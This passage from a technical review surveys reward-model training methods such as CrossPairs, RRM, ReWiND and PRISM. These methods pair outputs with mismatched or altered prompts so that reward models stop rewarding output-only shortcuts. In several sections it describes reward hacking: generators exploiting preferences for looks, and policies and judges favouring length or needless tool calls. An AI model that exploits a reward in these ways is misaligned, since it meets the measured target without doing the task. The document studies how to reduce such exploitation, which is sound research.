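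Some of the benefit could come from the visual questions themselves, whatever their format. To test this, Su and colleagues trained a model on the preference pairs along with data from the same five sources, written as ordinary questions and answers and trained with the usual loss for predicting text. That model averaged 82.2% on the caption tests and predicted preferences with 65.2% accuracy. It recovered 3.8 of the 6.9 points that CrossPairs recovered on the caption tests, so a little over half of the benefit didn't depend on the pairing. The rest may partly reflect the test format, since the tests involve choosing between two captions, which is what CrossPairs train.

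The same pattern appeared with another vision-language model, SmolVLM2-2.2B. Preference training lowered its average on the caption tests from 76.1% to 69.4%, and adding CrossPairs raised it to 73.6%. Preference accuracy was 58.4% without CrossPairs and 58.8% with them.

### Selecting and training with the new reward

A reward model can be more accurate on fixed pairs and still be a poor target for optimisation. Su and colleagues therefore used theirs for best-of-N selection on GenEval, whose prompts specify objects, counts, colours and positions. The table gives the percentage of selected images that count as correct on GenEval, for two fast image generators.

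| Reward model | SD-Turbo, N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 50 | FLUX.1-Schnell, N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.0 | 57.4 | 57.3 | 70.8 | 73.4 | 75.7 |
| PickScore | 53.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 70.1 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| ImageReward | 54.9 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 71.1 | 73.8 | 74.9 |
| HPSv3 | 53.7 | 58.4 | 62.4 | 71.2 | 74.2 | 75.5 |
| With CrossPairs | 55.4 | 61.0 | 64.5 | 71.8 | 75.2 | 78.1 |

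Su and colleagues report an average improvement of 4.0% from best-of-N selection, measured against other reward models rather than unselected images. At N = 50, their model led the strongest competitor by 2.1 points with SD-Turbo and 2.4 with FLUX.1-Schnell. The strongest competitor with FLUX.1-Schnell was CLIP, which has no preference training. At N = 4, the lead was within sampling noise. The version trained without CrossPairs was only slightly worse at this task, and not for every generator and value of N.

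Reinforcement learning produced a much larger difference between the two versions. Su and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts from Pick-a-Pic in separate runs with different reward models. With the CrossPairs model as the reward, the GenEval score reached 61.5% after 50 rounds of training. With the version that lacked CrossPairs, the score fell from about 46% after 10 rounds to about 39% after 50. On a second generator, SANA, the CrossPairs model raised the score to about 56%, while the version without CrossPairs again brought no improvement. The CrossPairs model outperformed other reward models by an average of 5.5%.

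The generator started out weak because it used only 10 denoising steps and no guidance, a technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt. The same generator scored 69% in the CANDOR experiments before any reward training, so 61.5% is not a high score for it. The comparison between rewards is still fair because every run used the same settings.

Optimising the reward without CrossPairs made the generator worse at following prompts, as would be expected if it was hacking the reward by exploiting a preference for looks. The model with CrossPairs showed no decline within 50 rounds, and its best-of-N results were still improving at N = 50. With CLIP and SD-Turbo, by contrast, the GenEval score peaked at 57.8% and then fell to 57.3%.

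However, Su and colleagues plot GenEval scores over training without the reward's own score, so their curves can't show whether the two diverged. GenEval also tests mostly the skills that CrossPairs target. A generator could draw the right number of objects and still exploit the reward through sharpness, attractive faces or odd textures. One published example, for the prompt "a photo of four stop signs", has the correct count but some distortions.

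Su and colleagues checked whether the images still looked good, using a model that predicts aesthetic ratings. Stable Diffusion's images scored 6.42 with either version of the reward, while SANA's scored 6.41 with CrossPairs and 6.50 without. By that model's ratings, then, the images followed prompts better without looking much worse. But a high aesthetic score can't rule out that training exploited a preference for good-looking images. Human ratings of both looks and accuracy, taken at several points in training, would be much better evidence.

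### Instructions that a robot did not follow

A reward model for robots scores how well an attempt, recorded on video, follows an instruction. Large collections of robot videos mostly show successes, and a model trained on those alone could give a high score to any competent-looking movement. Researchers have found different ways to add examples of failure.

In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained a reward model for an agent that moved coloured blocks on a small grid. The agent followed instructions such as one to put a red circle directly above a blue square, and the reward model estimated the probability that the current arrangement satisfied the instruction. Its positive examples came from a fixed set of instructions with matching arrangements, and its negatives were arrangements the agent produced while following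 its instruction. These negatives vary the output under one instruction, which is the opposite of a CrossPair.

This method can still discourage output-only shortcuts, though in a different way. If the reward model gave credit for any tidy arrangement, the agent would learn to make tidy arrangements under every instruction, and these would enter the training data as negatives. But as the agent improves, more of its arrangements satisfy the instruction, and the method labels those as failures too. The same problem occurs when a perturbed prompt happens to be true of the output.

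Bahdanau and colleagues dealt with this by ranking the agent's arrangements by the reward model's score and discarding the highest. Discarding 75% worked best, and the agent then succeeded in 99.5% of episodes. When they discarded fewer, the agent learned faster at first but began to get worse after 100 to 200 million steps. But discarding too many removes near misses, which score high and are the most informative negatives.

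The reward model generalised well within this simple world. When Bahdanau and colleagues held out 10% of the instructions, the agent did as well on them as on the rest. They also made red squares immovable, which cut success on instructions about red squares from 98% to 52%. Further training with the reward model frozen raised success to 69%, so the reward model was still useful when the agent had to find new ways to reach the same goals.

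Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, pair an instruction with a video of an unrelated task. Their reward model estimates progress from 0 to 1 after each frame. For a video y of T frames that fits the instruction x, and an unrelated video y′, the loss is

loss = Σₜ ( r(x, y up to frame t) − t/T )² + Σₜ r(x, y′ up to frame t)².

The loss has fixed targets, so the output-only term doesn't cancel, but a model that ignores the instruction still does badly. Suppose a video appears equally often with its own instruction and with an unrelated one. At the last frame, the target is 1 with its own instruction and 0 with the unrelated one. A model that considers only the video can do no better than predict 0.5 every time, which gives a squared error of 0.25. A model that recognises the task can bring the error to zero.

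Unrelated videos are easy for a reward model to reject, but they don't teach it to recognize a robot that attempts the right task and fails. To simulate such failures, Zhang and colleagues play part of a successful video backwards. If a robot reaches for a cup and grasps it, playing the last few frames in reverse makes it look as if the robot drops the cup. For a 10-frame video cut at frame 6 and rewound by three frames, the instruction stays the same while the progress targets rise to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

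Removing the rewound videos made the reward model worse at ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at new tasks, and its rank correlation with the correct order fell from 0.82 to 0.56. Removing the paraphrased instructions that a language model had written for each task lowered the correlation to 0.62. The full model distinguished well between the correct and incorrect instructions for videos of 17 new tasks, but it is unclear how much the unrelated videos contributed to this because none of the ablations removed them.

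When used as the reward for reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues' model raised a real two-armed robot's average success rate on five tasks from 12% to 68% in an hour of training. The strongest competing reward model from their simulations raised it from 8% to 10%. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the model resists hacking, because a person told the system when the robot had succeeded. That signal ended the attempt and added a bonus to the reward, so the robot had less to gain from only looking successful.

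Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, come closest to CrossPairs. They keep a successful video and replace its instruction with one the robot did not carry out, or only nearly did. A video of a robot putting a cup on a plate might get the instruction to put the cup in a bowl. They call this the inverse of hindsight experience replay, an older technique that turns failures into successes by relabelling them with a goal the agent happened to reach. The reward model learns to give each video a whole-number progress score from 1 to 5, and the same video has a high target score with its original instruction and a lower one with the replacement.

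They also cut successful videos short and keep the original instruction. A model can often recognise an unfinished movement from the video alone, so these examples do less to train it to use the instruction. Examples with altered instructions do more, but their videos always show a robot completing a task, never fumbling or dropping an object. The dataset also includes attempts from RoboArena, a project that evaluates robot policies.

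Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 attempts with human-checked scores. Their own models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, came first and fourth, ahead of much larger ones. The test set came from the same relabelling and clipping procedure as the training set, which gave their models an advantage. In a more independent test, rewards from the larger model trained a real robot to a higher success rate than rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but a lower one than rewards from people. These comparisons measure the benefit of the whole dataset, not the separate effects of the altered instructions and the shortened videos.

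An earlier experiment on three simulated tasks compared reward models at different stages of training. The models that scored held-out attempts more accurately also produced more successful robots, with a correlation of 0.83. This supports measuring a reward model's accuracy before using it. But the labels came from the simulator, so the experiment doesn't test whether relabelled instructions are a good way to improve accuracy.

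### Software agents and swapped constraints

For software agents, the specification may contain a budget, a deadline or a required order of steps. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents Plan-RewardBench, which tests whether reward models and language-model judges can choose the better of two trajectories for such a task. Most of the worse trajectories are natural mistakes by agents. Others come from small edits by a language model or from rules, such as one that drops or swaps a constraint.

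The edit changes the trajectory, not the instruction. Wang and colleagues discard any edit that would alter the user's request, so the benchmark consists entirely of shared-prompt pairs. A judge could sometimes find the worse trajectory without using the request, for instance if the agent states one budget at the start and applies another at the end.

The benchmark has 1,171 pairs in seven groups, and guessing would score 50%. The best judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70.0%, and the best scalar reward model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 69.2%. On the harder tasks with several user turns, no evaluator exceeded 69%. Accuracy fell sharply for very long inputs, and above 32,000 tokens several evaluators did worse than chance.

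The errors that Wang and colleagues describe show more about how judges use the instruction. When a user changed the request partway through, weak judges often preferred a trajectory that completed the original plan over one that followed the new instruction. Judges also tended to favour agents that called unnecessary tools over those that answered directly. The second error is an output-only shortcut, in which judges credit visible effort whether or not the task called for it.

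Judges that did better on Plan-RewardBench were also better at selecting trajectories. Wang and colleagues sampled four trajectories per task from one agent on BFCL, a separate test of tool use. Random selection scored 49.3%, and a judge that was close to chance on Plan-RewardBench scored 49.4%. Qwen-Plus's choices scored 55.1%, and a perfect selector would have scored 61.5%.

A true CrossPair for these agents would keep the trajectory and change the request, for example by lowering the budget from $500 to $300 for a trajectory in which the agent spent $450. But agents often restate the request as they work. If the trajectory includes "the budget is $500", a reward model could reject the altered request by comparing the two budgets, without checking what the agent spent. Worked math solutions that repeat the question create a similar problem.

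### One response, two images

When a model answers questions about images, the image is part of the specification. A shared-output pair can change the image and keep the question and answer fixed. A well-grounded answer should be more likely with the real image than with a blank or damaged one. If its probability hardly changes, the model is probably relying on the wording of the question and on what is usually true.

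Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives*, turn this comparison into a score. Let ℓ(image) be the average log-probability per token of a fixed answer given the real image, and ℓ(blank) the same quantity given a blank one. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

dependence on the image = [ ℓ(image) − ℓ(blank) ] / [ −ℓ(blank) ].

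If ℓ is −0.5 with the image and −2.0 without it, the score is 0.75. If ℓ is still −0.5 with the image but −0.6 without it, the score is only 0.17, and the answer depends little on the image.

Preference optimisation could train on such a pair directly, by raising a good answer's probability with the real image relative to the damaged one. But there is a complication in methods based on direct preference optimisation, which derives the reward from the generator's own probabilities:

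r(x, y) = β · log [ probability of y given x / its probability under the starting model ] + h(x).

The term h(x) cancels when we compare two answers to the same question and image, but not when we compare two images with the same answer. Omitting it from the loss assumes that h(x) is equal for the real and the damaged image, which may be wrong.

Liu, Chen and colleagues compare images only to prepare their training data. They select high-scoring examples, find the patches of each image that affect the score most, and black them out. The model then answers the question from the damaged image, and if the answer is wrong, it becomes a negative example for the original image. The final training step therefore compares different answers to the same question and image, as ordinary preference training does. The researchers use the damaged image to produce wrong answers that sound plausible to someone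 who hasn't seen the picture.

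## Mismatched prompts and responses in text reward models

A text preference dataset already contains wrong answers for each prompt, because a good response to one prompt is usually a bad response to another. A random mismatch might pair a question about mortgages with a soup recipe, which a reward model can reject by topic alone. If the two prompts are nearly identical, the wrong answer covers the right subject but misses a detail, such as whether the user asked about fixed or variable rates. Most methods for text use random mismatches, and most of their tests measure topic and length.

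### Training on similar prompts

Shen and colleagues used near mismatches for training as well as testing. They used the training portions of the same four datasets to build more items like those in their Contrast Instructions test, then added these items to the ordinary preference data. The table shows percentages averaged over the four datasets.

| Reward model (LLaMA-7B) | Response consistency | Instruction consistency | Ordinary preference accuracy |
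|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 53.6 | 49.4 | 75.6 |
| Synonyms and score averaging | 57.3 | 54.1 | 75.9 |
| Training on contrast items | 64.2 | 62.9 | 76.6 |
| People | 82.8 | 81.7 | – |

Shen and colleagues call the large gain in instruction consistency unfair because the training items have the same format as the test. The gain was largest for paraphrase (19.2 points) and translation (16.1), where the response restates a short text almost in full, and smaller for question answering (10.2) and summarisation (8.4). Ordinary preference accuracy rose by only 1.0 point, so it reflects little of the change.

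They then used reinforcement learning to train two LLaMA-7B policies on StackExchange questions, one with the standard reward model and one with a more consistent one. People rated the policies' answers to 500 questions, with "no" counting as 0%, "partly" or "unsure" as 50% and "yes" as 100%. With the more consistent reward model, usefulness rose from 50.9% to 57.8%, while factuality (49.1% to 50.0%) and relevance (92.4% to 92.2%) hardly changed.

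Both policies stayed on topic, so the gain in usefulness must come from finer differences between their answers. In one published example, a user asks whether "lemonade" is countable. The standard policy says the word can't refer to a single glass, then recommends ordering "a lemonade" in a restaurant, while the other policy gives a coherent answer. But the raters didn't check whether answers met particular constraints, so the experiment doesn't show that the second policy followed the details of the question more closely.

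It is also unclear which training method produced the more consistent reward model. Shen and colleagues identify that model in the main text as the one trained on contrast items, but in an appendix as the one trained with synonyms.

### Responses borrowed at random

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used random mismatches on a much larger scale in *RRM* (short for "robust reward model"). They describe preferences with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The prompt and the two responses together determine a contextual signal S, which measures how much better one response satisfies the prompt. The two responses alone determine an artifact A, such as a difference in length or formatting. One arrow runs from S to the preference label C, and the question is whether another runs from A to C. In the earlier algebra, S corresponds roughly to the gap in b(x, y) and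 A to the gap in a(y).

Liu and colleagues prove that ordinary preference data can't always settle this question, using the extreme case in which S and A are perfectly correlated. For example, if the better response is always the longer one, a model that rewards quality and one that rewards length make the same predictions.

One remedy combines each prompt with two other examples from the dataset, chosen at random. This gives six responses, only two of which belong to the prompt, and 15 possible pairs of responses.

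| Responses in the pair | Pairs per prompt | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both belong to the prompt | 1 | The original preference |
| One belongs to it | 8 | The one that belongs wins |
| Neither belongs to it | 6 | Tie |

The second rule ranks even a rejected response above the preferred response to another prompt. Liu and colleagues assume that a rejected response is usually still acceptable, because a language model wrote it for that prompt. Their reward model takes the prompt and both responses together and outputs the probability that the first response is better, so the training target for a tie is 50%.

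Most of the new pairs are too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary reward model on the original 700,000 pairs and ran it on a random half of the new ones. They kept a pair only if the model's predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. The resulting training set had 2.4 million examples, including the originals, so they kept about a third of the pairs they checked.

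The second rule discourages reward models from scoring responses without using the prompt. Before filtering, each response is the preferred one in four of these comparisons, under its own prompt, and the rejected one in four, under other prompts. Suppose a reward model ignores the prompt and scores the more polished response 2 points higher. Its loss is 0.13 when that response is the preferred one and 2.13 when it is the rejected one, for an average of 1.13. The loss would be only 0.69 if the model scored both responses equally.

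### Does this remove the effect of artifacts?

Liu and colleagues go further and state that a reward model trained on all three kinds of pair has no causal arrow from A to C. This doesn't follow, because the original pairs remain in the training data with their original labels.

Suppose people chose the longer of two relevant responses 80% of the time, only because it was longer. Suppose also that a reward model gives 10 points to any response that belongs to the prompt, adds 1.39 points if that response is long, and gives 0 points to any response that doesn't belong. When both responses belong and only one is long, the model gives the long one an 80% chance of being chosen, which is the best possible prediction. When only one response belongs, it scores at least 10 points higher than the other, and the loss is almost zero. When neither belongs, the scores are equal, which matches the tie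 label.

This model fits all three kinds of label, but it still uses length to choose between two relevant responses. Those are the comparisons that matter most in best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, where nearly all the candidates are on topic.

One could reply that this bonus for length depends on the prompt and therefore belongs to S. That would make the claim true, but the claim would no longer rule out a preference for length. The proof has a related weakness, because it relies on C being independent of A once the two responses are fixed, and fixing the responses also fixes their lengths. The condition therefore holds for an artifact like length whether or not the arrow exists.

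The method can still weaken a shortcut in practice, and the filter probably explains much of its effect on length. In the original data, the preferred response was the longer one in about 60% of pairs. After augmentation and filtering, preferred responses were shorter on average than rejected ones. Random pairing alone could not reverse the difference, since each response is preferred and rejected equally often. The filter must have kept a larger share of the pairs in which a short relevant response is preferred to a long irrelevant one, presumably because the ordinary model's bias towards length made it get many of those wrong. The ties seem to have mattered little, since the average length of a trained policy's responses changed by only one character when Liu and colleagues left them out.

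They also tested the method on an artifact they introduced themselves. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a random 10% of the preferred responses and trained both an ordinary reward model and an RRM on the result. In the original pairs, a response with the phrase always wins. Before filtering, the random pairs would give each such response four more wins and four losses, reducing its win rate to five in nine, or about 56%.

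For the test, they sampled 8 or 64 responses per prompt from a language model and added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of them. The RRM selected responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. This result is better evidence than the proof, because all the candidates were written for the prompt. It shows that the method reduced the model's reliance on one phrase, but it doesn't show whether the model noticed the request's details, because the phrase has nothing to do with the request.

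### What improved

RewardBench tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. Training Gemma-2-9B with RRM raised its average score from 80.61% to 84.15%. Its score on Chat Hard, which includes responses to subtly different instructions, rose from 51.54% to 65.57%, and its safety score rose from 78.54% to 83.90%. But its reasoning score fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and coding, but this would explain only a lack of improvement, not a decline.

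They also used both reward models to select responses and to prepare training data for direct preference optimization (DPO), for which the reward model picked the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. The next table gives results on AlpacaEval 2, which compares responses with GPT-4's. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for the tendency of longer responses to win. ODIN is an earlier method that removes only the effect of length.

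| Use and reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8, ordinary | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| Best of 8, RRM | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Best of 64, ordinary | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64, RRM | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| DPO, ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| DPO, ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| DPO, RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

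Much of the gain is related to length. With DPO, RRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 19 points but the ordinary win rate by only 2.2. ODIN, which addresses only length, achieved most of the same length-controlled gain. RRM's higher win rates on both measures suggest it did more than shorten responses, but AlpacaEval doesn't show whether the responses also paid better attention to detail.

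Two other groups later trained their own versions of RRM on samples of the same preference data, as baselines for their own methods: Mao and colleagues, and Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. The table shows how many points RRM added to the ordinary reward model's scores on three parts of RewardBench.

| Experiment | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
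|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 |
| Liu and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | +6.5 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| Mao and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B | +6 | +8 | +4 |
| Mao and colleagues, Mistral-7B | +3 | +5 | +1 |
| Lu and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 |
| Lu and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | +2.4 | −14.3 | +13.3 |

Only the improvement on Chat Hard appeared every time. It is also the result most relevant to near mismatches, though Chat Hard mixes several kinds of difficulty. The other changes seem to depend on the setup. Lu and colleagues' reward model scores each response separately, so they had to replace the tie labels with a penalty on the difference between two scores.

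The large drops in safety may come from the labelling rules. A harmless response is usually better than a harmful one whatever the prompt, but under the third rule the two tie if both came from other prompts. The second rule can even make a harmful response the winner. Liu and colleagues suggest filtering out such pairs with a separate safety model. Part of a(y), the term in the earlier algebra that depends only on the response, is therefore worth keeping.

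### Separating the prompt-free part of a preference

Mao and colleagues estimate how much of each preference comes from the responses alone, then change the order in which the reward model learns from the existing pairs. They add no mismatched pairs to the training data.

For two responses y₁ and y₂, let Δ(x) be the reward gap r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) under prompt x. Mao and colleagues split it into a prompt-free gap g, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-related gap Δ(x) − g. To choose g, they imagine that each gap produces a random preference label, which favours y₁ with probability σ(gap). They set two conditions:

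- The label from the prompt-related gap must share no information with the preference that remains after averaging over prompts.
- The label from the prompt-free gap must share no more information with the full preference than it shares with that average.

These conditions alone allow a useless answer. If the prompt-related gap is infinitely positive and the prompt-free gap infinitely negative, both labels are constant, so they share no information with anything. To exclude this, Mao and colleagues also make the prompt-related label as unpredictable as possible, by maximising its entropy. The solution is the value of g for which

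average over prompts x of σ( Δ(x) − g ) = 1/2.

The left side falls steadily as g rises, so a binary search can find g without a second reward model. In the earlier dog example with m = 0.4, the handsome image leads the plain one by 1.2 points under "two" and 2.8 points under "three". If the prompts are equally likely, g is 2.0 and the prompt-related gaps are −0.8 and +0.8. In less symmetrical cases, g differs from the average gap. If three equally likely prompts give gaps of 6, 0 and 0, the average is 2 but g is only about 1.1, because however large a gap is, its probability cannot exceed 1.

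The average weights each prompt by how likely it is to have led to these two responses. To compute it, Mao and colleagues draw prompts from the dataset and weight each one by the probability of the responses given that prompt, which they calculate or approximate. This is a problem when the responses are so specific that only the original prompt could plausibly have led to them. That prompt then gets nearly all the weight, and g is close to the whole gap even if the reward model judged every detail correctly.

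During training, the method sorts the pairs in each batch by the gap g, measured as the preferred response's lead. The model trains on pairs with a small or negative g, and the others return to the pool for a limited number of later attempts. A large positive g means that the model already favours the preferred response whatever the prompt, so training on that pair would teach it little or strengthen that bias.

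### Two tests of the prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues tested the idea with a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model on two datasets they built from SHP, a collection of human preferences. In the first, the preferred response was longer in 80% of pairs. With ordinary training, the prompt-free gap quickly began to favour longer responses. Their method prevented most of this and raised the RewardBench average from 50.6% to 55.8%. The score on Chat Hard rose only from 29.8% to 31.1%, so in this test the model relied less on length but was not much better at judging similar responses.

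The second dataset comes closer to training on altered prompts. For half of the original examples, Mao and colleagues added a copy with the same two responses, an extra instruction in the prompt, and the opposite label. If people had preferred the longer response, the extra instruction was to make the response "as short as possible", and the shorter one was labeled as better. If people had preferred the shorter response, the instruction was to make it as long as possible, and the longer one was labeled as better.

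Ordinary training on such data produced a model with a strong preference, independent of the prompt, for the responses that people had originally rejected, even though the data should in principle force a reward model to use the prompt. The model's RewardBench average was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for a model trained only on the original examples. Mao and colleagues think the added examples were easier to learn because response length was enough to predict their labels.

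Their method raised the average to 51.6%, mainly by prioritizing the original examples. The prompt-related gaps became positive for both kinds of example, which suggests that the model also learned to use the added instruction. But RewardBench measures general accuracy, so the recovery there shows that the altered prompts did less damage, not that they helped. The results suggest that giving the same responses opposite labels doesn't guarantee that a small model will learn to use the prompt.

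On ordinary preference data, Mao and colleagues' method raised LLaMA-3-8B's RewardBench average from 72% to 82%, compared with 77% for RRM. Its Chat Hard score rose from 50% to 59%. In best-of-32 selection on AlpacaEval 2, using reward models trained on SHP, the ordinary win rate rose from 45.1% to 48.3% and the length-controlled win rate from 35.8% to 44.7%. RRM left the ordinary win rate almost unchanged at 44.9%. The gains from Mao and colleagues' method therefore seem to involve more than length, but none of these tests measures the effect of changing one detail of a prompt.

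They use the prompt-free gap only to choose training pairs and do not use the prompt-related part as a reward. They explain that the split assumes the reward is the sum of the two parts, which may be inaccurate for some reward models and datasets.

### Recovering the request from the response

Lu and colleagues start from the idea that a response that meets a request should reveal what the request was. They train a decoder to predict a prompt from a response, which measures the prompt's intent directly. Crome, another method for tying rewards to a prompt's intent, relies instead on specially generated training examples.

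The dataset contains 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different language models. A network called a sparse autoencoder represents each response with a small number of active features. Its decoder uses those features to predict the prompt's embedding, a vector that represents the prompt's content. The error s(x, y) is the squared distance between the predicted and true embeddings, and a low error means that the response fits the prompt.

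The four responses share a request but differ in style, so the decoder should learn to rely on what they have in common. Lu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the decoder will approximately ignore style. One assumption, that style is independent of the prompt's intent, is often false because a request for code usually leads to code formatting.

They add the error to the Bradley-Terry loss for a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂:

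loss = − log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) + k · [ s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂) ] ).

If the preferred response also has the lower error, the added term is negative and the reward gap must grow to compensate. With ideal training, the new reward equals the ordinary reward minus k · s.

In their larger model k is 64,000, so tiny differences in error matter. If the preferred response's error is 0.0001 higher, the added term is 6.4. On a pair with no reward gap, this reduces the push from 0.5 to about 0.002. The term can therefore filter which pairs the reward model learns from, much like Mao and colleagues' selection.

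Lu and colleagues tested the decoder by rewriting 300 preferred responses to be longer or more flattering. The original had a lower error than the rewrite 87.7% of the time. Preferred responses had a lower error than rejected ones only 48.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. They see this as a sign that the decoder adds information human labels lack. It also means that the error is a poor guide to which of two relevant responses is better. As they acknowledge, a response can be closely related to the prompt and still be wrong.

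The full method raised Gemma-2-9B's RewardBench score, weighted by the number of test pairs, from 83.2% to 86.8%, and the 2-billion-parameter version's score from 72.5% to 74.5%. In the same experiments, RRM scored 85.9% with the larger model and 75.5% with the smaller. In best-of-8 selection, the ordinary win rate stayed at 41.0%, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%.

Lu and colleagues ran two further tests with the 9-billion-parameter models. In the first, they took preferred responses from the helpfulness data and wrote a long version and a short version of each with the same content. The ordinary reward model scored the short version higher only 24.6% of the time, and the new one did so 48.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a model unaffected by length. In the second, they also wrote a long version that drifted slightly from the user's question. The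 ordinary model scored the on-topic long version higher 50.0% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and the new model did so 64.2% of the time.

Those results concern length and topic. None of the rewrites changed a single number or constraint, and the decoder may not detect such a change if the prompt's embedding barely moves. The method also has trouble with harmful requests, because a refusal looks like a poor match to what the user asked for. Lu and colleagues switched the added term off for the most extreme cases, about 7% of the training pairs, but the larger model's safety score still fell from 89.7% to 88.2%.

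### Preferences from ordinary web text

Random mismatches don't require a preference dataset. Fan and colleagues used web text, with the opening of a passage as the specification and its true continuation as the preferred output. As in RRM, a reward model gains little by favoring certain continuations regardless of the opening, because each continuation can be preferred after its own opening and rejected after others.

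Fan and colleagues found that training on 11 million tokens of mathematical web text improved results on both versions of RewardBench, with similar gains across several families and sizes of starting model. The reward models also improved performance in mathematics when used for best-of-N selection and policy training. They matched or exceeded strong supervised reward models of similar size.

This is a surprisingly good result for training that never compares a right answer with a wrong one. Matching topics alone seems unlikely to explain it, because solutions to the same problem share a topic. A continuation from another mathematical text may contain the wrong symbols or quantities, and rejecting it could require the model to follow the argument. But these experiments do not separate the ability to follow an argument from a general preference for coherent text, which would also help select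 correct solutions.

Using web text saves a little money, but its main advantage is that there is so much of it. Fan and colleagues list costs of about $2,170 for generating and judging the 340,025 pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, or less than one cent per pair.

### A correct step at the wrong time

Worked solutions can supply near mismatches without any editing. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so the specification is the problem plus the steps so far, and the output it judges is the next step. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, use a later step from the same solution as a wrong next step. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for example, the final root may be correct, but it shouldn't come directly after the first line.

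Agrawal and colleagues' method, PRISM, addresses a tendency of process reward models to accept wrong steps. In PRM800K, a common training set, 73.1% of steps are correct, although only 14.2% of complete solutions are. They got about 26,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect step from existing labels, and adding later steps increased this to about 220,000. They did not use random steps from other problems, which are too easy to reject, or artificial edits, which might leave recognisable traces.

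The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss for two possible next steps that follow the same beginning. Agrawal and colleagues also introduce harder pairs gradually and discard any pair in which the wrong step currently scores higher, which they consider too difficult to learn from reliably. Liu and colleagues' filter, by contrast, keeps pairs that the ordinary model gets wrong.

The table shows how often different versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted wrong steps and rejected correct ones on PRMBench, a test of step-by-step reasoning.

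| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Pairwise loss, existing labels | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Ordinary loss, later steps added | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The later steps helped little with the ordinary loss, which judges each step separately, but helped much more when combined with the pairwise loss and the gradual introduction of harder pairs. These results concern detail more directly than those for RRM or web text, because a wrong step usually belongs to the right problem. However, the detail is in the reasoning so far, and the experiments don't change the problem while keeping the solution.

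The later steps also allow a possible shortcut. In every such pair, the correct step comes earlier in the solution than the wrong one. A model could rank all of these pairs correctly by giving lower scores to steps that look like conclusions, without checking whether they follow from the previous steps. Such a model would reject valid final steps, which might explain some of the increase in rejected correct steps. Agrawal and colleagues could test this by reporting the errors separately for early and late steps.

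They argue that accepting wrong steps does more harm than rejecting correct ones. Suppose a fraction p of solutions is correct, and a reward model accepts a fraction α of the wrong ones and rejects a fraction β of the correct ones. With many samples, choosing at random among the accepted solutions gives a correct one with probability

p(1 − β) / [ p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α ].

Agrawal and colleagues prove the two special cases where α or β is zero. If α is zero, the probability reaches 1 for any β below 1, so rejecting correct solutions only increases the number of samples needed. When both errors occur, however, β also lowers the limit. If the rates in the table applied to whole solutions and 30% of solutions were correct, the limit would be 37% for the original model and 44% for PRISM. PRISM's limit would be 47% if it rejected correct solutions only as often as the original model does.

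PRISM improved best-of-N selection and guided search in both mathematics and coding. Its results as a reward for reinforcement learning were mixed. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 42.5% on GSM8K when trained with PRISM and 31.2% when trained with the original reward model. With PRISM, its score on MATH-500, a harder set of problems, was 1.6 points higher, but its scores on two other difficult sets, Minerva and Olympiad, were 0.4 and 1.0 points lower.

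## Edits that leave clues, and rewordings that should not matter

Training a reward model to prefer "two dogs" to "three dogs" works as intended only under three conditions. The altered prompt must describe the output incorrectly. It must differ from the original only in meaning, so that nothing else reveals the edit. And what the model learns must help with errors that the edits don't cover. Researchers have tested these conditions mostly on CLIP, the starting point for several image reward models, so much of the evidence about reward models is indirect.

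### Altered prompts that are still true

An altered prompt that still fits the output is called a false negative. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a caption about a man and a child on a sofa. Replacing "child" with "girl" makes the caption false only if the child is a boy.

False negatives do more harm than random labelling errors. The original and edited captions both match the image, so the reward model can lower its loss only by using differences in their wording. It may learn to mark down "girl", or any phrase typical of edited captions.

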